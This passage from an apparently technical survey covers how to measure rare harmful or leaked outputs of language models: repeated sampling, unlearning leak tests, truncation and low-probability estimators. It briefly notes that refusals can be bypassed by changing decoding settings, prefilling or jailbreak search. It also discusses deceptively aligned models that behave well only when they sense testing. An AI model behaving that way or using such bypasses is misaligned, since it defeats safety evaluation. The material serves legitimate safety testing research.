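Repeating each prompt fewer times still reveals some of the problem. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) estimates that testing each prompt once misclassifies 7.6% of prompts as safe or unsafe. Its flip rate, or how often a model switches between refusing and complying on the same prompt, was 19.4% at temperature 1 and 7.8% at temperature 0 (greedy decoding). The flips at temperature 0 may come from rounding differences between runs on parallel hardware. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) also found failures when repeating the same prompts under conservative decoding settings, and warns that tests with three or fewer answers per prompt can't rule them out.

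### Testing whether a model has forgotten

Unlearning methods alter a trained model so that it no longer reveals certain information, such as private data or dangerous knowledge. Evaluators usually ask the model for the information and grade its greedy answer. This can show that the information is no longer the model's most likely answer, but the model may still give it with a probability of 5% or 10%.

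Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had altered to forget the Harry Potter books. They drew 1,024 answers to each question and counted an answer as a leak if it contained the relevant keyword. From the number of leaks S in n answers, they computed an upper bound on the probability that the next answer leaks:

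upper bound = B(1 − α; S + 1, n − S)

B is a quantile of the beta distribution, and α is the accepted chance that the bound is too low, set to 1%. With no leaks in 1,024 answers, the upper bound on the chance of a leak is 0.45%.

Greedy decoding suggested that the model had forgotten the books. But for 38% of the questions, the upper bound on the leak rate was above 10%. A bound that high requires about 80 leaks in 1,024 answers, so the model leaked in roughly 8% or more of its answers to these questions. The leaks were common enough that a tester who read 50 sampled answers to such a question would have less than a 2% chance of seeing none.

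For scores that aren't simply yes or no, such as the overlap between an answer and the correct text, Scholten and colleagues use a different bound:

P(score > x) ≤ observed share of scores above x + √( ln(1/α) / 2n )

The last term is about 4.7% for 1,024 answers, even if none of them leaks. A tester would need about 230 million answers to bring it down to 1 in 10,000. The yes-or-no bound reaches the same level with about 46,000 answers, provided that none leaks. Testing for rare leaks therefore takes far fewer answers if the tester chooses a threshold in advance and counts the answers above it.

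Scholten and colleagues also tested three models by sampling 1,024 answers to each of 100 harmful requests, and again found that greedy decoding made the models look safer than they were. For the individual requests they plotted, the samples were more toxic on average than the greedy answer. Beyer and colleagues' larger comparison found no such difference on average, so the difference probably varies from request to request.

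A follow-up explains how the averages can agree while the answers to individual questions change. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, used TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, some of whom the model must forget. For one unlearned model, 19% of 400 greedy answers leaked. Under sampling, the questions with a leaking greedy answer leaked only 62% of the time, while those with a safe greedy answer leaked 11% of the time. The overall average barely moved:

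0.19 × 0.624 + 0.81 × 0.107 ≈ 0.205

Under greedy decoding, 81% of the questions appeared safe, but the model leaked in about one in nine sampled answers to those questions. A tester who looked only at the averages would miss this and conclude that greedy decoding was a good substitute for sampling.

### Measuring the worst of many answers

The measure that Reisizadeh and colleagues propose, leak@k, is the expected score of the most revealing answer among k. If each answer either leaks or doesn't, they estimate it from n answers, c of which leak, as

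leak@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The formula gives the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain at least one leak. With two leaks in 200 answers, for example, leak@64 is 54%. The estimator is unbiased, and because it uses all 200 answers, it varies less than drawing 64 and checking for a leak.

The table gives their TOFU results for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model at temperature 1 without truncation. An automatic classifier labeled each answer by whether it implied the correct one.

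| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 29% | 64% | 89% |
| Retrained without the data | 17% | 38% | 62% |
| NPO | 21% | 48% | 75% |
| NPO with an entropy penalty | 25% | 51% | 76% |
| BLUR-NPO | 11% | 31% | 55% |
| LoUK | 5% | 20% | 60% |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4% |

The last five rows are unlearning methods. LoUK looks better than BLUR-NPO with one answer but worse with 128. Scholten and colleagues proposed the entropy penalty as a remedy, which trains the model to give less varied answers about the forgotten topic. It reduced leaks in their experiments but didn't help in this one.

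The second row shows that a model can get a high best-of-many score without having the information. The retrained model never saw the facts to be forgotten, all about fictional authors, yet it scored 62% with 128 answers. Presumably it guessed some answers, such as an author's genre, and the classifier misjudged others. NPO's 75% is only 13 points above the retrained model's score. *Divergence Decoding* (2026) appropriately compares its unlearning method with a retrained model and reports that one version matches it on leak@k.

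RULE-GradDiff, Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method, repeatedly samples answers during training, collects those that leak information and trains the model against them. The resulting model answers correctly much less often than a model that has to guess. This may be desirable if any correct answer is harmful, but it suggests that the model has learned which answers to avoid, so the low score doesn't prove that the information is gone.

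Leakage depended heavily on the decoding settings. With top-p at 0.2, leakage on TOFU stayed nearly constant as the number of answers grew, even at temperature 1. This top-p setting is close to greedy decoding, because only the most likely token is kept whenever its probability is at least 20%. With top-p at 1, the models leaked even at temperature 0.2. On WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, a model unlearned with another method, RMU, also leaked almost nothing when temperature and top-p were low, but leaked clearly when both were 1.

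A cutoff can block a whole leaked answer by excluding the token that starts it. Reisizadeh and colleagues asked one unlearned model for the price of a driving test in Northern Ireland, £45.50. In the leaking answers, the model gave the "4" after the pound sign an average probability of 18%. Once it had written that digit, it gave the following digits much higher probabilities, such as 64% for the "5". These averages come from only two leaking answers.

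### The case for testing a truncated model

A developer could object that many of these tests use sampling settings that users never encounter. If a product samples with top-p at 0.95 and top-k at 64, its users can never receive a harmful answer that requires a token removed by those cutoffs, so counting such answers would overstate the danger. Angell and colleagues report their 10,000-sample test only at temperature 1, so it is unknown how many of the harmful answers could still occur with a typical product's cutoff.

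Developers also have good reasons to truncate. Suppose that at each step, thousands of tokens that make no sense in context have a combined probability of 1%. A 200-token answer then has an 87% chance of containing at least one of them. The model also continues from each such token, so one bad choice can make the rest of the answer incoherent.

Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022) give a theoretical reason to distrust a model's least likely tokens. They treat a language model's distribution as a mixture of the true distribution of human text and a smoothing distribution that gives every token a little probability. Training encourages this smoothing because the loss is infinite if the model gives zero probability to a token that then appears. In this view, truncation is an attempt to undo the smoothing, and some of the tokens it removes were never plausible continuations.

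Finlayson and colleagues' *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) describes a second source of error. A model computes tens of thousands of logits from a hidden state with only a few thousand entries, so it can't represent every possible distribution over the vocabulary. Some tokens will get too much probability even after perfect training. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, every token above a high enough probability threshold has nonzero probability in the true distribution.

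This argument is strong for text quality. For safety, it supports truncating the product's output, but it doesn't justify ignoring the tail when testing a product that doesn't truncate. "Error" here means a departure from human text, and a harmful answer is just as bad for the user if the model overestimated its probability. If the sampler can draw the answer, its probability under the model is what matters for safety, even if that probability is a poor estimate of what a person would write.

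Common cutoffs also remove many tokens that people use. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) ran five open models over human-written fiction, news and encyclopedia articles and checked whether the cutoffs would have kept each token the writer chose.

| Cutoff | Human-chosen tokens excluded |
|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 10 | 18.1% |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 8.1% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 8.0% |
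| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 3.9% |

The writer's token was typically the model's first or second choice, but a few tokens ranked so low that the average rank was between 50 and 155. The share of the writer's tokens that each cutoff excluded closely matched the probability it removed, as expected if the tail were roughly accurate overall, though Garcés Arias and colleagues caution that the match doesn't rule out model error. We also can't infer the probability of a particular harmful token from an accurate total.

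These figures suggest that a cutoff is better at blocking particular wordings than at blocking content. If 4% of tokens were excluded independently, only 1.7% of 100-token human-written passages could still be generated word for word. But instructions blocked in one wording might easily get through in more predictable words. Independence is a simplifying assumption, and the texts in this study were ordinary prose, not harmful answers.

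Epsilon sampling, one of the rules that Hewitt and colleagues proposed, would delete rare tokens more reliably than top-p because it removes every token below a fixed probability. In Garcés Arias and colleagues' test, a floor of 0.0003 excluded 4.2% of human-chosen tokens, about half as many as top-p at 0.9 did. That floor would also delete a "Sure" with a probability of 1 in 10,000, unless it was the likeliest token, whereas top-p might keep it in a flat distribution.

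Products can protect refusals more directly. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) describes a sampler that first generates the opening of the greedy answer and keeps it if it is a refusal. This is feasible because refusals are so uniform. On one set of harmful requests, 87 of 91 greedy refusals by a Qwen model began with the same words, "I'm sorry, but I". At a temperature of 2, 43% of samples on refused prompts departed from the greedy opening within four tokens, and about half of those no longer matched a known refusal. That temperature is unusually high, but the sampler should work at lower ones too. If a product uses this sampler, a greedy test is a sensible way to find out which requests the product will refuse.

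### When the cutoff doesn't protect

Greedy or truncated decoding protects against rare harmful outputs only while those settings stay in place. Angell and colleagues cite 2023 work by Huang and colleagues showing that changing only the decoding settings could make models answer requests they would otherwise refuse. A developer who lets customers adjust top-p or temperature needs to test the least restrictive settings customers can choose.

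If the model's weights can be downloaded, the publisher can't control the sampler. Anyone can run the model without a cutoff, or start its reply with the first word of a harmful answer. A test with the publisher's recommended settings would then measure only how the model behaves for users who keep those settings.

Later training can also move a token out of the tail. If fine-tuning adds 7 to the logit of "Sure" and leaves the others unchanged, the token's probability rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 10%. If it is then the second most likely token, a 0.95 nucleus keeps it. For this reason, *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) tests unlearned models both by drawing 200 untruncated samples to estimate leak@64 and by briefly fine-tuning on the forgotten data to see how easily the information returns. Untruncated sampling can't replace the fine-tuning test, because no one has shown that a suppressed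 answer's probability predicts how easily training restores it.

Even with fixed settings, a cutoff can't remove a completion that is rare only because it requires a long run of tokens that are each fairly likely. The clearest evidence comes from Scholten and colleagues' experiments, which used top-p at 0.9 throughout, a stricter setting than in many products. The model that was supposed to have unlearned Harry Potter still leaked information about it, and none of those leaks needed a token that the cutoff removes. But the leaks were fairly common, so the experiments don't measure how much truncation would reduce harmful answers with probabilities near 1 in 10,000.

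### Matching the test to the product or the full model

To predict how many harmful answers a product will give, a tester should sample with its exact settings, including temperature, and apply any output filters it uses. To find out whether training has removed a behaviour, or whether it's safe to release the weights, the tester should sample without truncation. A company that runs its own model and may later change the settings needs both results.

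The tester also has to check which settings are actually in effect. Garcés Arias and colleagues note that a text-generation library's defaults can truncate more than the chosen setting suggests. A tester who sets top-p to 1 may therefore still be sampling from a truncated distribution.

In principle, untruncated samples can provide both results. If P is the model's full distribution, the product's risk is

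risk with cutoff = Σ P(x) · w(x) · h(x), summed over all completions x

Samples from the full model can be reweighted to describe the truncated model. The weight w(x) of an output x is zero if the cutoff would delete any of its tokens. Otherwise it is 1 / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_T), where T is the number of tokens in x and Z_t is the total probability of the tokens that the cutoff keeps at step t. This is importance sampling with the full model as the proposal. The full model meets the support condition for any cutoff because it can produce every output that the truncated model can. Truncated samples can't be reweighted to describe the full model in the same way because they never include outputs with deleted tokens.

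The method discards many samples when answers are long. If the cutoff removes 1% of the probability at each step, about 37% of 100-token answers remain. If it removes 5%, only 0.6% remain, which leaves about 59 usable answers out of 10,000, each with a weight of 169. Unless the answers are short or the cutoff is mild, it's better to draw a separate set of samples with the product's settings.

The low survival rate also makes deleted tokens easy to misinterpret. A harmful answer may contain a deleted token without depending on it. For example, the token could be an unusual adjective in a paragraph that would be just as harmful without it. Only the separate set of samples can show whether the product still gives harmful answers with different wording.

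The same choice arises for interpretability tools. The OmniLens top-k lenses for LLaMA-3-8B are trained on the 512 most likely tokens at each position, which include every token that a top-64 sampler could output there. If a product uses such a sampler, the training cutoff excludes no next token that a user could see. The cutoff may still matter to a researcher who uses the lens to look for concepts that the model isn't about to express.

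## Estimating rare single-token outputs in small transformers

Checking an estimate of one in a billion takes billions of samples. Researchers can draw that many from a small enough model. Wu and Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), used such models to build a benchmark for low probability estimation, their name for estimating the probability of an output too rare to appear in a practical number of samples. They did not choose any of the target outputs for being harmful. The benchmark measures how far each method's estimates are from the true probabilities.

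### The benchmark

The models decode greedily, so only the prompt is random. For a target token t, each method has to estimate

p = P( t is the model's most likely next token after x ), for a random prompt x

Wu and Hilton wrote eight recipes for generating artificial prompts of 21 to 34 tokens, with nearly every token picked independently of the others. The recipes produce text such as hexadecimal characters, jumbled English words, jumbled Spanish words and fragments of Python code ending in a colon. The researchers ran transformers with one, two and four layers on about 4.3 billion (2³²) prompts per recipe and counted how often each token was the model's top prediction. For each model and recipe, they then picked up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion.

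Each method could run the model about 65,536 (2¹⁶) times. In that many runs, plain sampling would get less than one hit on average even for the most common targets, so it would usually estimate their probability as zero.

The reference values also come from counts, so the smallest are imprecise. A token with a probability of one in a billion should rank first about 4.3 times in 4.3 billion prompts, which gives a relative error of 48%. The error falls to 15% for a probability of one in 100 million. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) criticizes such sparse counts and reports reference probabilities down to one in a billion for sampled text from models with up to 2.6 billion parameters.

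### Searching for prompts that trigger the token

Wu and Hilton's two importance samplers differ in the proposal from which they draw prompts. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) changes the probability of each prompt token separately:

q_i(x) ∝ p_i(x) · exp( s_i(x) / T )

Here p_i(x) is the original probability of token x at position i, and T sets how strongly the sampler favours high scores. The score s_i(x) is an average gradient that approximates how much the target's logit would rise if x were at position i.

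The scores and the sampled prompts depend on each other, so ITGIS updates them in rounds. It starts with every score at zero, draws 256 prompts, computes the gradients, updates the scores and draws the next 256 prompts from the new distribution. After 256 rounds, it averages the importance sampling estimates from all rounds.

This works badly when the target depends on a combination of tokens. If the model outputs the target only when the last two prompt tokens match, no single token deserves a high score. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores the whole prompt instead:

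q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp( M_t(x) / T )

M_t(x) is the target's logit after prompt x. There are too many prompts to sample from q directly, so MHIS takes a random walk through them. At each step it picks a position, uses the gradient to propose a replacement token, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk visit prompts in proportion to q in the long run. It discards the first third of the walk and reweights the rest.

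Wu and Hilton adapted the replacement step from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method for finding jailbreaks. They point out that a tester can turn any method of searching for bad prompts into an estimator this way, provided they can compute the weights. The search's main weakness remains, because the estimate is exactly zero if the search never finds a prompt that produces the token.

### Recombining activations

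Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) works without finding such a prompt. It runs the model on 65,536 ordinary random prompts and records the activations just before the unembedding. It then whitens the activations, changing coordinates so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. In these coordinates, it finds the shortest vector that would give the target token the highest logit, and splits each recorded vector into a part a along that direction and a remainder b.

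The final step pairs every a with every b, including those from different prompts:

estimate = (1/n²) · number of pairs (i, j) for which a_i + b_j makes t the most likely token

With n = 65,536, this gives about 4.3 billion synthetic vectors, as many as there are prompts in the reference run. For any given b, the values of a that give the target token the highest logit form a single interval, so the program can sort the a's and count how many fall inside instead of checking every vector.

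Suppose the model outputs the target token only when a is unusually large and b has some unusual property, and that each condition holds independently on 1 in 10,000 prompts. On average, about 6.6 of the recorded prompts would meet each condition, but almost certainly none would meet both. Pairing every recorded a with every recorded b produces about 43 successes in 4.3 billion pairs, which is the correct rate of 1 in 100 million.

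Pairing a with other remainders helps only if both parts affect the outcome. The method also assumes that a and b are independent, but whitening only removes correlation between them. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples, it improved for a while and then levelled off, still behind the importance samplers. They attribute this limit to the independence assumption.

### The 2024 ranking and its calibration

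To score an estimate e against the true probability p, Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss:

loss = p/e − ln(p/e) − 1

The loss depends only on the ratio between the estimated and true probabilities, so errors on very rare tokens count as much as errors on more common ones. An estimate ten times too low gives a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high gives a loss of 1.4. An estimate of zero gives an infinite loss, which was a problem because several methods often returned zero.

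They dealt with this by replacing every estimate e with a·e^c + b before scoring it. For each method and prompt recipe, they chose a, b and c to minimize the loss against the true probabilities of all tokens except the one being scored. The average losses after calibration were as follows.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve fitted to the logit gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
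| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The importance samplers beat QLD on average, with ITGIS best on the smallest model and MHIS best on the two larger ones. Wu and Hilton think that larger models respond more to combinations of tokens, which ITGIS can't capture. But the order varied a lot between recipes, and QLD beat MHIS on jumbled Spanish words in all three models. Even the best methods were imprecise, since a loss of 1.5 corresponds to an estimate about eleven times too high or four times too low.

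According to the Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, more advanced importance sampling methods might have done better than the ones tested, but the researchers didn't implement them because they were more interested in activation methods.

The calibration matters because the constant b replaces every zero estimate with a small, sensible probability, and a corrects estimates that tend to be too high or too low by a fixed factor. A tester working with a new model has no true probabilities to use in choosing a and b.

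### Low estimates as a training target

Wu and Hilton kept working on activation methods despite the ranking because they want to use the estimates in training. If an estimate is a differentiable function of the model's weights, a developer can adjust the weights to lower it. With an importance sampler, this amounts to ordinary adversarial training, in which the developer finds bad prompts and trains on them. An activation method could in principle reduce the probability of a behaviour that nobody has triggered.

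The paper gives the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code, to show why a method that doesn't search for inputs might be needed. It is practically impossible to find an input that produces a chosen hash, so an importance sampler would return zero. Treating the hash as random gives the probability directly.

The main motivating case is deceptive alignment, in which a model looks for signs that it is in training and behaves well only while it sees them. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) imagined a model that misbehaves once it believes the year is 2032. To trigger it, a tester would have to fake convincing news from 2032, and the model might notice inconsistencies. Hilton suggested randomizing the details, such as the president's name, so that a tiny share of the prompts would be convincing. An estimator might then detect from the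 model's internals that three neurons, each responding to one detail, would together trigger the bad behaviour, even if no tested prompt had activated all three.

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* adds that even a rough estimate could be useful. A model skilled at deception should still occasionally mistake a test for the real world, while a harmless model would almost never take a complex catastrophic action by accident. Their probabilities of catastrophic action should therefore differ by a large factor, even if both are tiny.

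This argument requires a program that reliably recognizes a catastrophic action, which ARC says it doesn't know how to build. It also requires an estimator that accounts for dependence. In the 2032 example, the three checks would tend to succeed together because genuine news from 2032 would satisfy them all, so multiplying their separate probabilities could give an answer far below the true one. Training against a flawed estimator could also change the model's weights in a way that lowers the estimate but not the actual probability. The benchmark doesn't test any of this because its targets are arbitrary tokens.

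### Splitting in activation space

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reran the benchmark with a new activation method and without the calibration. Their method adapts adaptive multilevel splitting, a technique from rare-event simulation that replaces one very rare event with a series of fairly common ones. It scores each whitened activation vector u by how close the target token is to winning:

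s(u) = logit of t − highest logit of any other token

The target wins when the score rises above zero. The program starts with 2,000 vectors recorded from random prompts, sets a threshold that 40% of them pass, and drops the rest. It copies the survivors until there are 2,000 again, then moves each copy about at random, rejecting any move that falls below the threshold. It repeats the process with higher thresholds until the threshold reaches zero. The estimate is the product of the shares that survived:

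estimate = 0.4 × 0.4 × … × (share surviving the last round)

Estimating a probability of one in a billion takes about 23 rounds. With 2,000 independent vectors, the relative error would be about 3% for each round's share and about 13% over all 23 rounds.

The random moves prevent that accuracy in practice. They have to keep the vectors in the same distribution as the model's real activations above the threshold, and nobody has a formula for that distribution. Parulekar and Liu substitute a fitted distribution, called a prior, in which each whitened coordinate independently follows a Student-t distribution, which resembles a bell curve but makes extreme values more likely. Ideal splitting is unbiased for whatever distribution the moves follow, so here it would give an unbiased estimate of the target's probability under the prior rather than under the benchmark's prompts. Running it for longer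 doesn't remove the difference. The moves may also reach activations that no actual prompt can produce.

Whether the method works can depend on the prior. Parulekar and Liu tried several priors on 12 target tokens with hexadecimal prompts and the two-layer model. With a bell curve, 11 of the 12 estimates were at least a thousand times too low. Only one was that low with their default prior, which has heavier tails, and none were with a prior whose tails were heavier still. On two other recipes, the prior mattered much less.

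Repeating the estimate wouldn't have exposed these errors. When Parulekar and Liu ran the method five times per token, the runs agreed closely, and differences between them accounted for at most 1.2% of the variance in the error. In Beck and Zuev's convection example, a one-sided proposal also gave consistent but wrong answers.

### Zeros, overestimates and what each costs

Parulekar and Liu also proposed a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero, so they could score every method's raw output. For a true probability p and an estimate e, it is

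loss = p^(α−2) · ∫ (t − p) · (t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = p to t = e

The integral runs from the true value to the estimate and adds up the distance from the truth, giving more weight to values near zero. A larger α penalizes underestimates more. The small constant ε keeps the loss finite at zero. If ε is zero, α = 2 gives exactly the Itakura–Saito loss, and α = 1.5 penalizes tenfold overestimates and tenfold underestimates equally. The loss can also give extra weight to the rarest tokens, but the results below don't use this option.

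| Loss | Layers | ITGIS | MHIS | QLD | Activation splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric (α = 1.5) | 1 | 225 | 456 | 67 | 17 |
| Symmetric (α = 1.5) | 2 | 443 | 453 | 54 | 51 |
| Symmetric (α = 1.5) | 4 | 707 | 380 | 47 | 28 |
| Underestimates cost more (α = 2) | 1 | 83,800 | 312,000 | 8 | 670 |
| Underestimates cost more (α = 2) | 2 | 338,000 | 285,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| Underestimates cost more (α = 2) | 4 | 538,000 | 279,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

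The importance samplers did badly because they often found no prompt that triggered the rarest tokens, and so returned an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu call this zero collapse. A zero would be easy to misread in a safety test, because the samplers return it both when the output is impossible and when the search fails.

The penalty for estimating zero depends partly on ε, which the evaluator chooses. With the symmetric loss and the ε used here, an estimate of zero gives a loss of about 30 if the true probability is one in a billion, but about 3,400 if it is 1 in 100,000. The samplers' high average losses must therefore come largely from the more likely targets, which were easier to sample. When Parulekar and Liu varied ε over four orders of magnitude, activation splitting kept its lead under the symmetric loss on the one- and four-layer models.

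QLD tends to overestimate instead, especially for the rarest tokens. For one-layer targets with only 5 to 19 hits in the reference run, its average symmetric loss was 139, which is the loss from an estimate about 5,000 times too high. An estimate of zero for any of these tokens would give a loss below 70, so zeros can't explain QLD's average, and always answering zero would have produced a lower loss.

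The α = 2 loss penalizes the same overestimates only lightly. An estimate 5,000 times too high has a loss of about 7.5, hardly more than one that is ten times too low. QLD overtakes activation splitting in the lower half of the table because its estimates, though worse overall, tend to be too high rather than too low.

QLD isn't reliably cautious, though. It must have badly underestimated some tokens' probabilities to average a loss of 2,017 on the two-layer model, because even a millionfold overestimate gives a loss of only about 13. Nearly all of that average comes from the hexadecimal prompts.

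Parulekar and Liu advise choosing the method according to which error matters more. Someone auditing a model for catastrophic failures may prefer to overestimate a probability. But an estimate 5,000 times too high turns 1 in a billion into 1 in 200,000, and if a method does this to most rare outputs, an auditor can't use it to decide which ones need attention.

Activation splitting's lead is less secure than the upper half of the table suggests. It beat QLD for tokens with fewer than 2,000 reference hits (a probability below about 1 in 2 million), but QLD was better for more common tokens on the two- and four-layer models. When Parulekar and Liu removed the tokens with the least reliable reference counts, activation splitting no longer beat QLD consistently under the symmetric loss, especially on the two-layer model.

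Activation splitting also takes a lot of computation. On the two-layer model, one estimate took 408 seconds, compared with 132 for MHIS, 72 for ITGIS and just over one for QLD. By the paper's operation counts, that is as much computation as roughly 8 million plain samples. The same plain samples can be used for every target token, but activation splitting has to be rerun for each one. Estimating all 256 targets for one recipe would therefore take about as many operations as 2 billion plain samples, nearly half the reference run. The method makes more sense for testing a few particular tokens.

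### Why the two papers disagree

Wu and Hilton ranked the importance samplers above QLD, but Parulekar and Liu ranked them far below it. The shape of the loss doesn't explain this disagreement, because QLD also performs much better than the samplers at α = 2, where Parulekar and Liu's loss is almost the same as Wu and Hilton's.

Parulekar and Liu also dropped the calibration, so the importance samplers' estimates of zero were scored as zero, and fixed an error in the published QLD code that had made QLD's results worse. Wu and Hilton had mentioned minor bugs in the same routine but didn't expect them to affect the results. Neither paper measures the effects of the two changes separately, but dropping the calibration is probably the main reason the results differ, because without it an estimate of zero is penalized so heavily.

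Wu and Hilton's ranking measures how much information each method's output contains about the true probability, after someone has rescaled the output using the true probabilities. The newer ranking measures how wrong the raw output would be, which is closer to what a safety tester needs to know. A tester could try calibrating a method on tokens common enough to measure directly. Both papers already use such tokens, with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, to tune their methods' settings. It isn't known whether a correction that works for these tokens would also work for tokens a thousand times rarer.

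### Estimates without samples

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses no samples, but only for networks much simpler than a transformer. These networks have fully connected layers with random, untrained weights, and their inputs follow a known bell-shaped distribution. Starting from that distribution, the method approximates the averages and correlations of the activations at each layer, and how far they depart from a bell curve, from those of the layer before. In one test, Wu and colleagues estimated the probability of crossing a high threshold near the output, using about as much computation as 5,695 plain samples. The relative error stayed below 30% down to probabilities of about 1 in 570,000, and the method outperformed the alternatives down to nearly 1 in 57 million. They also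 successfully trained a small network by minimizing a sample-free estimate of its loss, though slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training. Trained weights contain structure that the method doesn't yet account for, so the result doesn't carry over to language models.

### From one token to a harmful answer

All the transformer results come from models with at most four layers, and Parulekar and Liu say nobody has tested whether the error patterns persist at modern scale. The rare event is also a single token, which a developer could block. Wu and Hilton suggest defining the event by another model's judgment, such as whether GPT-4 finds a bug in the code a model writes. An importance sampler could use that definition if it could find such cases. QLD and activation splitting would need substantial changes, because both must determine from a single activation vector whether the event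 has happened.

The experiments also used a known prompt distribution, which real testers don't have. ITGIS and MHIS need the exact probability of every prompt to compute their weights, and no one has a formula for what users will type. The activation methods need only a sample of prompts, so they could run on logged conversations, but the estimates would then apply only to conversations like those in the log.

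Greedy decoding also rules out rare answers to ordinary prompts. Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of these rare answers with importance sampling.

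## Importance sampling with an unsafe version of the model

To measure a prompt's query risk, a tester needs harmful answers, but a safety-tuned model rarely produces them. Angell and colleagues therefore sample from an altered copy of the model that produces them more often. The copy serves as the proposal in importance sampling, so each harmful answer x gets the weight P(x)/Q(x), where P is the original model's probability and Q is the copy's. The method works well where testers can check it against plain sampling, but it can badly underestimate the risk if the original model can give harmful answers that the copy rarely produces.

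### Building the unsafe version

Angell and colleagues make the unsafe version by activation steering, which shifts a model's hidden states in a chosen direction while it generates text. Here the shift makes refusals less likely. Steering needs no retraining, and the tester can adjust its strength.

An answer's weight is a product with one ratio per token:

weight = [ P(x₁) / Q(x₁) ] · [ P(x₂) / Q(x₂) ] · … · [ P(x_T) / Q(x_T) ]

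Small differences in token probabilities multiply over the length of an answer. If the copy gives each of an answer's 100 tokens a probability 5% higher than the original does, the answer's weight is about 1/130. Steering too hard makes harmful answers common but gives them very uneven weights, so Angell and colleagues keep the proposal close to the original in two ways.

The first is to mix the two models' probabilities for every token v:

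Q_mix(v) = (1 − α) · Q(v) + α · P(v)

This caps each token's ratio at 1/α. The ratios multiply, so the limit for a whole answer is much looser. With α at 0.5, the weight of a 20-token answer could in theory reach about a million. Choosing one of the two models with equal probability to write each whole answer would cap the weight at 2.

The other option is to let the unsafe version write only the first few tokens and then switch back to the original model. After the switch, both models in the ratio are the same, so every later token contributes a factor of exactly 1 and the weight depends only on the opening tokens. This probably suits refusals well, since a model's first few words often determine whether it refuses.

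### Choosing the settings by cross-entropy

The steering strength, the mixing share α and the switching point together make up the settings, φ. Angell and colleagues look for the φ that brings the proposal closest to the ideal one, Q*, which would draw only harmful answers, in proportion to their original probabilities. The measure of closeness, KL(Q* ‖ Q_φ), splits into two sums:

KL(Q* ‖ Q_φ) = Σ Q*(x) · log Q*(x) − Σ Q*(x) · log Q_φ(x)

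Only the second sum depends on φ. Because Q*(x) is proportional to P(x) · h(x), where h(x) is the judge's verdict, importance sampling can estimate that sum too. The tester draws k pilot answers from versions of the model with random settings, then picks the φ with the lowest value of

loss(φ) = − (1/k) · Σ w(xᵢ) · h(xᵢ) · log Q_φ(xᵢ), summed over the pilot answers

Here w(x) is the original model's probability divided by the pilot's. This is the cross-entropy method, and it takes little compute because the tester can score every candidate setting on the same pilot answers without generating new text. Angell and colleagues ran the search on 10% of the StrongREJECT requests and used the selected settings for all of them. At 500 samples, the chosen proposal had lower error than the proposals with other steering strengths on every model they compared.

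In theory, minimizing this particular divergence reduces the number of samples needed. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* builds on a result by Chatterjee and Diaconis that an accurate estimate takes roughly e^KL samples. If the proposal is the original model itself, the KL is ln(1/p), so the rule gives 1/p samples, or 10,000 for a risk of 1 in 10,000. A proposal with a KL of 5 nats would need about 150. The paper also proves that a low KL guarantees a reasonable share of harmful samples. A high share of harmful samples doesn't guarantee a low KL, because a copy that always complies in one fixed style would produce only harmful answers but poorly match the ways in which the original model fails.

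If a kind of harmful answer never appears in the pilot, it has no influence on the settings the search selects.

### How well the estimates match plain sampling

For the five models in their repeated-sampling test, Angell and colleagues estimated how often each of the 313 StrongREJECT requests would get a harmful answer, using 1,000 answers from the unsafe version. They compared each estimate with the harmful share of 10,000 answers from plain sampling, and most of the estimates fell close to this reference. The method also needed far fewer answers than plain sampling to approach the reference. Using 500 or 1,000 answers instead of 10,000 reduces the number of answers by a factor of 10 to 20.

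The evidence gets weaker as the risk falls. At a risk of 1 in 1,000, the reference is based on about ten harmful answers, which is enough for a fair comparison. At 1 in 10,000 it is based on about one, and a single harmful answer in 10,000 is consistent with a risk anywhere from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800, at 95% confidence. So the claim that 500 samples can measure a risk of 1 in 10,000 holds for the order of magnitude, but the reference is too imprecise to confirm anything finer.

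Angell and colleagues also left out requests for which none of the reference's 10,000 plain answers was harmful. Among requests with a true risk of 1 in 100,000, about nine in ten would be left out, and the reference estimate for the rest would be at least ten times too high. The comparison also omits any request for which the method gave a substantial risk estimate but the plain answers contained no harm.

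In another comparison, 500 samples from the unsafe version gave a nonzero risk estimate for many more requests than 1,000 plain samples did. This shows that the method is sensitive, but not that it is accurate, because a single flagged answer makes the estimate nonzero, however small that answer's weight.

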